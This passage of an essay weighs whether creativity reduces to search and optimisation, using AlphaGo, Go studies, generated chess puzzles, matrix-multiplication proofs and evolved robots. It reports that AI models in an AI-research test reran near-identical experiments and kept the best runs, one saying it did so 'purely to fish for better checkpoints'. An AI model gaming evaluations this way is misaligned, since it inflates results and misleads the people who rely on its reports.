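Yudkowsky, by his own account a very weak chess player, imagined playing against a computer that chooses moves using his own predictions of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. For any position, he estimates how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move, and the computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. He would therefore make the same forecast for either opponent in any given position, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov.

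The same probabilities support opposite forecasts because Kasparov's choice depends on whether a move is good, and the computer's doesn't. Suppose a position allows a strange queen sacrifice, which Yudkowsky thinks has a 5% chance of being sound. He expects Kasparov to play it half the time if it is sound and one time in a thousand if it isn't. The overall probability that Kasparov plays it is

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.026,

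so the computer also plays it 2.6% of the time. The sacrifice has a surprisal of about 5.3 bits whichever opponent makes it. But if Kasparov makes it, the chance that it is sound jumps from 5% to about 96%, and Yudkowsky groans. If the computer makes it, the chance stays at 5%, and he rubs his hands.

This is possible only because Yudkowsky is not logically omniscient, meaning that he can't work out everything that follows from what he knows. If he were, he would know from the rules of chess whether the sacrifice was sound. If it was, he would give Kasparov a 50% chance of playing it, and a computer using his probabilities would play it just as often. He could also multiply the probabilities of successive moves to get the probability of every possible game, then add up the probabilities of the games that Kasparov wins. The total would be the same for the computer, so he could not expect to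 beat it and lose to Kasparov. Yudkowsky can't do that calculation. He knows that Kasparov usually wins, but he can't use that to predict single moves better.

One reader objected that a calibrated forecaster would give dreadful moves almost no probability, so the computer would hardly ever make them. That is true of moves even a weak player can see are dreadful. But a weak player can't tell a bad sacrifice from a brilliant one, so he has to give both some probability, and the computer will play both. Another reader pointed out that the computer improves with its forecaster, and would be formidable if Kasparov supplied the probabilities.

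The thought experiment also clarifies the case of the gambler who picks the winning horse with a pin. Now and then the computer will play a brilliant sacrifice by luck, as good and as improbable as if Kasparov had played it. But the computer's choice has no connection to the move's merit. A definition of creativity that required this connection would exclude both the pin and the computer. It would also bring creativity closer to optimisation, because a process that tends to choose things for their merit is optimising to some extent.

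### How AlphaGo combined prediction with search

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, contained something much like the randomised Kasparov. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, far too many to check.

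AlphaGo's first component was a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict strong human players' next moves. It predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. The team then made a copy and had it play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting it to favour moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

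The second component, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. Training it on many positions from the same game had worked badly, because the network memorised the results of particular games.

A tree search joined the two. It explored possible continuations thousands of times, and at each step it took the move *a* with the highest value of

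Q(*a*) + *u*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is proportional to P(*a*) / (1 + N(*a*)).

Q is the average result found so far after the move, P is the policy network's probability, and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

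P is a search ordering, since it determines where the program looks first. Q is closer to a preference ordering, and it gradually comes to influence the search more than P does. If a popular move has P = 0.3 and an odd one has P = 0.0001, the popular move's bonus is at first 3,000 times as large. After the search has tried the popular move 2,999 times, the two bonuses are equal. If the odd move then leads to good positions, its Q rises and the search keeps returning to it despite its low P.

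Silver and colleagues also found that the network trained on human games supplied better values of P than the self-taught copy, although the copy was the stronger player. They suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy concentrated on a single move. This complicates the commenter's advice to bring the search ordering into line with the preference ordering. When estimates of what is best are still unreliable, a searcher may do better with an ordering that gives weight to several promising options.

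### Move 37

This design beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 in Seoul, a later version won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally above a white one, a move known as a shoulder hit. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who was there with the DeepMind team, recalls that players thought the person placing the stones had made a mistake. Michael Redmond, a top professional who was commentating, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to answer. He later said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a calculating machine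 until he saw the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The famous figure for the move's improbability comes from Google's report on the match that month, which gave it "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Fan Hui, in a text on Google Arts & Culture, attributes the number to AlphaGo's calculations, so it was probably the policy network's estimate. If so, AlphaGo's search initially ranked the move near the bottom, as human players would have. That fits Fan Hui's finding from the match data, reported in his commentary in *Learning to Play* (2026), that AlphaGo had not been considering the move at all a few turns earlier.

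A probability of 1 in 10,000 is less remarkable in Go than it sounds. If 200 of the 250 legal moves in a typical position each have that probability, they add up to 2%, so a human player would make one of them about once in fifty turns, or once or twice a game. Most would be blunders or slips. As with Kasparov's sacrifice, the improbability mattered because the move came from a player with good reasons for its choices.

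### KataGo's second opinion

KataGo is a free Go program, much stronger than any human, that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its main developer later analysed move 37 with a recent version, whose policy network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The developer called it a good move, but said that both players had other options about equally good, and that the estimated chances of winning barely changed over that move and the next few. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), an earlier analysis with KataGo, similarly found that the program would have exchanged one other pair of moves before playing the same shoulder hit.

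Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, instead calls the move "decisive" in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Both accounts could be accurate, because a stone can play a large part in a win even if a different one would have led to another win just as easily. But judging whether the move made AlphaGo more likely to win requires comparing it with the alternatives, and the developer's evidence is better for that.

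The move's surprisal fell from log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits under AlphaGo's network to log₂ 4 = 2 bits under KataGo's. Both figures could be right, because the networks estimate different things. AlphaGo's estimated how likely a strong human was to choose the move, while KataGo's estimates how likely its own search is to choose it, which is much closer to a judgement of good play. Measuring how far human expectations have shifted would require comparing a network trained on human games from recent years with one trained on games from before 2016.

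The comparison does prove that a network can put this move among its first few candidates without looking ahead, so nothing about the move itself requires a long search. The developer thinks brute force would never have found it, because there are no sharp tactics to work out. The continuations are fairly obvious, and the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next fifty to a hundred moves. AlphaGo's value network could supply that judgement when its policy network had not, while in KataGo much of it has become part of how the search orders moves.

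This supports the reader who said that creativity is having a good search ordering. It also partly supports the reader who blamed surprises on a bad one, since human players were overlooking a good type of move. They had not been careless, though, because the better ordering came from more games of self-play than any person could have played or studied. Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor that started from the rules alone, rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over many centuries, then dropped some of them for sequences of its own. The rules implied all of that knowledge from the beginning, so the players' mistake came from being unable to do enough computation to work it out.

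Move 37 also shows that Yudkowsky's definition is vague about how far above the alternatives a creative solution must rank. If several conventional moves were about as good, AlphaGo gained almost nothing by choosing Move 37 over them, yet only Move 37 counts as a creative surprise. That is probably right, since people do call an unusual solution creative even when an ordinary one would have worked. But then the move is creative because it was unfamiliar, and optimisation explains only why it was good enough to play.

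### Move 78 and what strong programs miss

Lee won the fourth game after playing a surprising move of his own. In a position he seemed to be losing, he wedged a white stone between black ones on move 78. Google gave this move the same odds as move 37, 1 in 10,000. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that the wedge prompted a fatal mistake by AlphaGo.

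The formula that let AlphaGo find move 37 may also have made it miss move 78. A contributor to a forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, suggested that the search would have spent little effort on the wedge before Lee played it, because the move's probability was so low. The search can still try an unlikely move at the start of the tree after a few thousand attempts. It tries an unlikely reply several moves deep far less often, because it has to reach that position first and then pass over all the likelier replies.

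The wedge's place in a preference ordering is less clear than it looked at the time. Redmond reviewed the game carefully and told Garlock the next day that the move didn't actually work, because AlphaGo would have kept its lead with the right answer. But AlphaGo answered wrongly, and Lee won. If moves are ranked by their results against a perfect opponent, the wedge is no better than other losing moves and counts as a failed trick. For a player who is already behind, it is more sensible to rank moves by their chance of beating the actual opponent, and that ranking puts the wedge near the top, as a creative surprise.

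Later programs still have weaknesses of this kind. KataGo's developer says that the best Go programs are strongest in quiet positions, where many plausible moves differ slightly in value, and weakest at calculating long, sharp sequences in which one exact reply matters. Professionals still occasionally out-calculate them in such sequences, though nobody outplays them in general judgement. The network's initial move choices are also often wrong, and the search has to filter out the blunders. A probability of 25% before search therefore does not prove that a move is good.

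Newer programs have also kept surpassing older ones. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, one version of AlphaGo beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11 a few months later. An ordering can improve greatly and still rank some good moves near the bottom. Nobody has found a perfect ordering for full-sized Go, so every player, human or machine, can expect to be surprised at times.

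### Human players after AlphaGo

If creative surprises are a sign of a poor search ordering, players who learn from them should get better, and the surprises should wear off. Go has unusually good records for checking this. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using the first sixty moves of each game. For every move, they had the Go program KataGo find the best alternative and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. A move's quality was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. They also identified each game's novel move, the first to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained.

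The average quality of players' moves changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then rose sharply. Players also started leaving known sequences earlier in the game. Before the new programs, novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards both kinds improved, but novel moves improved by an extra 0.52 points, which left them about 0.09 points worse.

New moves in professional Go used to be worse on average than old ones, and they are now only slightly worse. This corrects the usual story, in which AI made human play more creative. Players seem to have gained a better sense of which unfamiliar moves are worth trying.

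Human players probably didn't improve only by memorising the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed the improvement. Move quality also rose after the twentieth move, by which point 99% of games are unique, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records, so that copied ideas would no longer count as new. However, these tests can't show that novelty caused the better play.

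A natural experiment provides stronger evidence that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how computers have changed elite play, describes Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software. Their play did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did improve significantly. In all these results, however, researchers measure quality by a program's evaluations, so players who study with similar programs will score well partly because they have learned to choose the moves those programs rate highly. But those programs beat everyone, so their evaluations are a reasonable guide to what wins.

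Over a longer period, the effect of Go programs on human openings looks small. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, measured how varied the first two moves were in 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, and how much their distribution changed from one period to the next. The rate of change jumped in 2018 and then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. Players developed no major new family of openings. They were much more inventive in the early 1930s, when a few young professionals in Japan abandoned openings that had been standard for centuries, although most of their experiments later disappeared.

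The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Two opening moves are a very coarse description of a game, and players can keep them while changing move eight. But Beheim also found the same temporary jump in moves three to five, and his data run three years longer. A review from September 2026, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, takes his result as a warning against inferring lasting change from a burst of novelty.

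If players were correcting their search ordering, one would expect a burst that fades. They would try good moves they had been ignoring, keep the ones that work, and settle into a new routine. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites evidence that human moves have matched those of a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, when such a program became public. The change also extends beyond openings. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since AI arrived, professionals have kept more interdependent situations going at once, as the programs do. Silver says the idea behind move 37 now seems reasonable to players and has become part of Go knowledge. The move is as good as it was in 2016 but has lost most of its surprise,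 so calling it creative now can only mean that it was creative then.

### Chess puzzles designed to surprise

If a creative surprise is a candidate that ranks low at first and high in the end, a program should be able to search for such candidates directly. Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025). They used a chess engine's shallow search to represent intuition and its deep search to represent the truth. They counted a position as counter-intuitive if the best move looked poor in the shallow search and the engine settled on it only after searching deeply.

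Their final score gave a weight of 0.8 to the point at which the engine Stockfish settles on the solution, and 0.1 to a term that favours solutions that capture little. They chose the weights using 84 positions that people had labelled counter-intuitive or ordinary. A puzzle also needed a single solution whose winning chances were at least 0.5 higher than those of the second-best move. Move 37 would fail an equivalent test in Go, because KataGo rated other moves about as highly.

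The team trained a network on puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website, and then rewarded it for producing positions that passed both tests. The share that passed rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% for the Lichess puzzles themselves. But when the reward was the only constraint, the network produced the same high-scoring puzzle over and over. It also filled boards with extra queens and knights, and produced positions that were hard only for the engine, for example because the defender could give a series of pointless checks. The researchers had to add rules that penalised repetition and unrealistic boards. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Its method reduced the problem by specifying the winning move in advance, which forced the network to produce puzzles with different solutions.

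Eight strong players then rated forty puzzles from 0 to 3, ten from each of four sources. All forty had passed both tests.

| Source of puzzles | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, then selected with help from experienced players | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| Chess books | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Generated, selected automatically | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Lichess | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

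The four sources rank in the same order for creativity as for counter-intuitiveness, as Yudkowsky's definition would predict. With so few puzzles and raters, the gap between the top two is too small to mean much. The gap between the book puzzles and the Lichess ones is more informative. Puzzles in both sets had a unique best move that an engine was slow to find, yet the raters thought the book puzzles considerably more creative. This may be partly because an engine's shallow search is a poor model of human intuition, since the raters also found the Lichess solutions less counter-intuitive. But experienced players chose the best generated set by picking the positions they liked from the high-scoring ones, so they were applying a preference ordering that Feng and colleagues had not managed to write down.

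## Matrix multiplication: surprises where the ranking of solutions is exact

In matrix multiplication, unlike in chess puzzles, anyone can write down the whole preference ordering. Among methods that always give the right answer, those that use fewer arithmetic operations rank higher. Nobody disputes this ranking, and a computer can count the operations.

A matrix is a grid of numbers. To find the number in row *i* and column *j* of the product of two matrices A and B, you multiply row *i* of A by column *j* of B, term by term, and add up the results. Computer graphics, statistics and neural networks all rely on this operation, so even a small reduction in the computation it takes would be useful.

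### Seven multiplications instead of eight

In *Fast matrix multiplication*, Pietraho (2022) writes out the ordinary method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices. The top left entry of the product is *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁, and the other three entries have the same form. Each entry takes two multiplications, so the whole product takes eight. For two *n* × *n* matrices, the method takes *n* multiplications for each of *n*² entries, or *n*³ in total.

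In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough for the 2 × 2 case:

- M₁ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂)
- M₂ = (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂)*b*₁₁
- M₃ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂)
- M₄ = *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁)
- M₅ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂
- M₆ = (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂)
- M₇ = (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂)

The four entries of the product are then

*c*₁₁ = M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇
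*c*₁₂ = M₃ + M₅
*c*₂₁ = M₂ + M₄
*c*₂₂ = M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆.

The second line is the easiest to check. M₃ + M₅ is *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, and the two middle terms cancel, leaving the correct entry. The term *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ appears in no entry of the product. Someone looking for a method with fewer multiplications would be unlikely to start by computing terms she doesn't need, so Strassen's scheme comes late in any natural search ordering.

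For a single pair of 2 × 2 matrices of numbers, the scheme is worse than the ordinary method, because it uses 7 multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions instead of 8 and 4. It helps with large matrices, where you can cut each matrix into four quarters and use the same formulas with quarters in place of numbers. The formulas still work because they always keep the part from A on the left and the part from B on the right, and the product of two matrices usually depends on their order.

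Each of the seven products is now a multiplication of half-sized matrices, and you can cut those into quarters too. If *n* = 2ᵏ, then after *k* rounds you have done 7ᵏ multiplications of single numbers, and

7ᵏ = 7^(log₂ *n*) = *n*^(log₂ 7) ≈ *n*^2.807.

For matrices with 1,024 rows, that is about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The additions increase the total by a constant factor but don't change the exponent. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) uses this as the starting point for a series of faster methods.

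If you count additions as well as multiplications, which method uses fewer operations depends on the size of the matrices. One round of Strassen's scheme first beats the ordinary method at 16 × 16, by 7,872 operations to 7,936. Theorists avoid this complication by ranking methods by their exponent alone, and they write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can reach or approach as the matrices grow. This ranking is exact, but it ignores constant factors, however large.

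### AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve

Strassen's scheme is hard to find even though the ranking of solutions is exact. Each of his products multiplies a combination of the four *a*s by a combination of the four *b*s. If the coefficients are limited to −1, 0 and 1, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 such products, and about 5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose seven of them in order. Nearly all of these choices fail to multiply matrices, and the preference ordering only compares methods that work, so it doesn't rank a near miss above any other failure.

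The best algorithm is much harder to find for larger matrices. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist Virginia Vassilevska Williams points out that people can't look at a 100 × 100 matrix and think of the best algorithm, so they build on methods for small ones.

In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for methods with few multiplications into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication in the method, and the score is the number of moves the player takes to reach all zeros, with fewer being better. A neural network proposed moves, and a tree search like AlphaGo's explored them. For 4 × 4 matrices, applying Strassen's scheme twice takes 49 multiplications.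 AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For some matrix sizes, it also found thousands of different methods, far more than researchers had known about.

Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved on one of AlphaTensor's results, reducing the number of multiplications used for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 from 96 to 95.

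AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, used general-purpose language models to propose changes to a program that searched for multiplication methods. The system ran and scored each new version, and kept an archive of varied programs to build on. One result was a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Some programmers were surprised that a model trained on all kinds of text could help with such a narrow problem.

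Its designers scored each program on the best count of multiplications it reached and on how often it reached that count from different random starts. The second measure gave the system something to improve while the count stayed the same. The designers were adding information to an exact preference ordering to make it usable for search.

A method Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 already multiplied 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with 48 multiplications. But it relies on *ab* equalling *ba*, so you can't apply it to blocks. AlphaEvolve's method works on blocks, and its exponent is log₄ 48 ≈ 2.79. Theorists already had methods with exponents near 2.37, but these save time only on matrices too large for anyone to use.

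### The exponent is 9/4

Any method has to write down *n*² entries, so the exponent ω cannot be below 2. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions come down to "a sense of how the world should be". *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes decades of work that lowered the upper bound to about 2.371, while the lower bound stayed at 2.

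In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November it released a proof that ω is at least 9/4. Together they imply that ω is exactly 9/4. Both came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 research questions. By late November the company's collection held 730 manuscripts in 375 families, according to 凤凰网's news report *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026). The model had formalised about 42% of the main results, so a computer could check every step of those proofs. In October OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts that lacked these checks after someone found a wrong sign.

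The idea behind the upper bound is surprisingly simple. It concerns polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2*z* + *z*². Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, isolated the model's construction and generalised it. Suppose you want to multiply one polynomial A by each of P₁, P₂, … up to P꜀₊₁, but can afford only *c* multiplications. You multiply A by the differences P₁ − *z*P₂, P₂ − *z*P₃ and so on. Then you multiply the second result by *z*, the third by *z*², and so on, and add everything up. Nearly all the terms cancel, and what remains is

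AP₁ − *z*ᶜAP꜀₊₁.

If *c* is large enough, these two products occupy different powers of *z*, so you can read off AP₁ and work out the others one after another. This gives *c* + 1 products from *c* multiplications. But each difference is one coefficient longer than the polynomials you started with, which cancels the saving.

The model's construction also uses the empty powers of *z* between the two remaining products. There is room there for part of one more product, so *c* multiplications now give *c* + 2 results. Pass applies the trick repeatedly in many variables and turns it into a scheme like Strassen's, with an exponent as close as you like to

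(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10, the exponent is 2.367, slightly below the previous record. As *c* grows, the two logarithms approach 3/*c* and 2/*c*, so the exponent approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

OpenAI's original proof showed that such methods exist but did not construct one. Pass gave an explicit algorithm, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier reports that another group also showed that this type of argument can't give an exponent below 9/4.

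That still allowed for a completely different method with a lower exponent. The November proof ruled this out by contradiction. If an algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, you could use it repeatedly to shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate theorem allows.

### Two kinds of surprise

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that the answer shocked him, but that he was more shocked that anybody could prove a lower bound above 2. He had expected such a proof to be nearly as hard as solving the most famous open problem in his field.

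Only the first shock suggests that experts had made a mistake. Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2, although he saw no strong argument for it. On learning that it wasn't, someone who had been 95% sure got log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of surprisal, while someone who had thought the chances were even got 1 bit. The extra 3.3 bits came from overconfidence, which people could have avoided with the information they had. But they failed to find the proof because they hadn't done the necessary computation, since the proof was 111 pages long and relied on other new results.

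The lower bound also rules out some surprises that once seemed possible. Before November, many researchers hoped to find a method with an exponent of 2.1. The probability of finding one is now zero. When methods are ranked by exponent, no future method can do better than the limit that Pass's methods already approach.

A proved limit ends surprise only under the ranking it applies to, and other rankings still leave plenty of room for it. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous. A method with an exponent of 2.5 that ran quickly on real computers would be far more useful, and it would surprise a lot of people. The lower bound is also weak for small matrices. It shows that, for any *n* of at least 2, at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are needed. For 2 × 2 matrices that comes to 3, although mathematicians proved long ago that the true minimum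 is 7.

### Checking an answer and finding one

The problem Aaronson had in mind is P versus NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check. The question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

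In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered a machine that could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps. He wrote that such a machine could take over mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions. 新智元's Chinese article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts the letter.

Aaronson and the mathematician Avi Wigderson have extended the argument to creative work in general. If P equalled NP and a program could quickly recognise a good proof, design or piece of music, a program could also quickly produce one. Creative leaps would have no special value, because anyone able to appreciate a great symphony could compose one. This is probably the strongest argument that creativity could reduce to optimisation, since the ability to produce good work would follow from the preference ordering alone.

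It has two weak points. First, somebody must write down the test. That is easy for proofs, but nobody has written a program that recognises great symphonies, and Feng and colleagues couldn't fully specify a test even for chess puzzles. Second, "quickly" includes methods that take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be useless in practice. Basu and Sabin similarly say that a proof that P equals NP would make codes breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

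Most computer scientists think P and NP are different, but the question was still open in late November 2026. That month, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a matrix, the determinant and the permanent, whose formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute, and the new proofs show that the permanent isn't, at least for methods built from additions and multiplications. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%, up from 95%.

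Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't protect creative work from automation. It would show that no quick method solves every case of certain problems. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, a method could fail on the hardest cases and still do very well on the problems people care about.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions that had complicated the study of prime numbers for decades, do not exist. The original proof took eight pages, and Ben Green of Oxford cut it to five. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman took the existence of such proofs as a strong hint that P and NP differ, since experts can check five pages in hours but had failed for decades to find them. That seems too strong, because the example shows only that the proof was hard for people to find, and a model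 did find it.

### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

A proof can be new and valuable even if it contains no new idea and only applies known techniques with great persistence. Mathematicians' comments suggest that only some of the recent results contain new ideas.

Aaronson describes the VP ≠ VNP proofs as a "highly nontrivial" way of compressing computations, followed by diagonalisation, which he calls the oldest trick in the book. Diagonalisation means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. The proofs do not use the elaborate programme other researchers had developed for the problem. OpenAI's upper bound for matrix multiplication similarly combined a new construction with a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s.

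The clearest testimony comes from Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, three computer scientists who published a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. They say that AI generated the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified. We have good reason to believe them, since they are giving away credit for their own paper.

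The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is harder to judge. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove it, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the proof's ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Until then, nobody can say how many of those ideas are new. The proof therefore ranks at the top for correctness, where the ordering is exact, but its rank for insight, which mathematicians also care about, is still unclear.

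### Is an exact ranking enough?

An exact ranking of solutions isn't enough by itself to guide a search. On a combination lock, the ranking is exact, since one combination opens the lock and the others don't, but it doesn't help you choose which to try next. A good search also needs promising candidates, or a score that rises as you get closer to the solution.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI models had a score to improve but still searched badly. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch then compared their methods with one that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

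Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% once Epoch allowed for how much the method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method gained almost nothing.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, so a useless method can look like an improvement. Repeated attempts are much less likely to get a wrong proof past a proof checker, because the checker gives the same result for the same proof each time.

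The resources each attempt uses also matter. A model can discard a failed line of a proof and lose almost nothing, whereas each training experiment uses up part of a limited budget. OpenAI could put thousands of questions to its model and publish only some of the results, so the published results show what the search can find but not how often it fails.

Better ideas alone wouldn't have closed the gap in Epoch's test. Two newer models knew about the published method but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly reimplementing the method. Fable 5.1 tried it and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the full paper, and it fell short too. These models had trouble carrying out an idea and judging when to persist with it, and a preference ordering over finished methods doesn't help with either.

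Models do better when measurements are quick and reliable. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that sped up one calculation in the protein-folding program AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said its strategy was similar to the best people's, "but executed better". By contrast, people made some of the deeper improvements in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. One of these, a new training technique called Muon, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that agents make progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify.

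An exact ranking also covers only the question somebody asked. While proving its lower bound for matrix multiplication, OpenAI's model also proved that any circuit for testing whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers had wanted a result like this since the 1970s. Nobody at OpenAI noticed it, but two outside mathematicians did when they read the proof after its release.

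## Evolved robots: when the stated goal misleads the search

Scoring candidates by how close they are to the solution can still lead a search away from it. Researchers in evolutionary computation have studied this problem closely because their programs depend heavily on scores. These programs keep a population of candidate designs, score each one, copy the best with small random changes, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of generations. If the wrong candidates score highest, the program keeps copying them.

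### A robot in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, evolved simulated robots that had to find their way out of a maze. Each robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show roughly where the exit is. A small neural network turns these readings into steering and speed, and evolution changes the network. The obvious score is

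300 − (distance from the robot's final position to the exit).

The harder of their two mazes has a dead end that comes close to the exit. A robot that stops there scores well. To do better, its descendants would have to leave the dead end and travel away from the exit for a while, but robots that go only part of the way score worse and are less likely to leave copies. Researchers call such a score deceptive. Lehman and Stanley's longer paper, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), compares this problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together.

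Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and favours robots that end up somewhere new. It works as follows.

1. Run each robot and record its behaviour, which here means only the place where it stopped.
2. Find the *k* nearest stopping places among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. Lehman and Stanley used *k* = 15.
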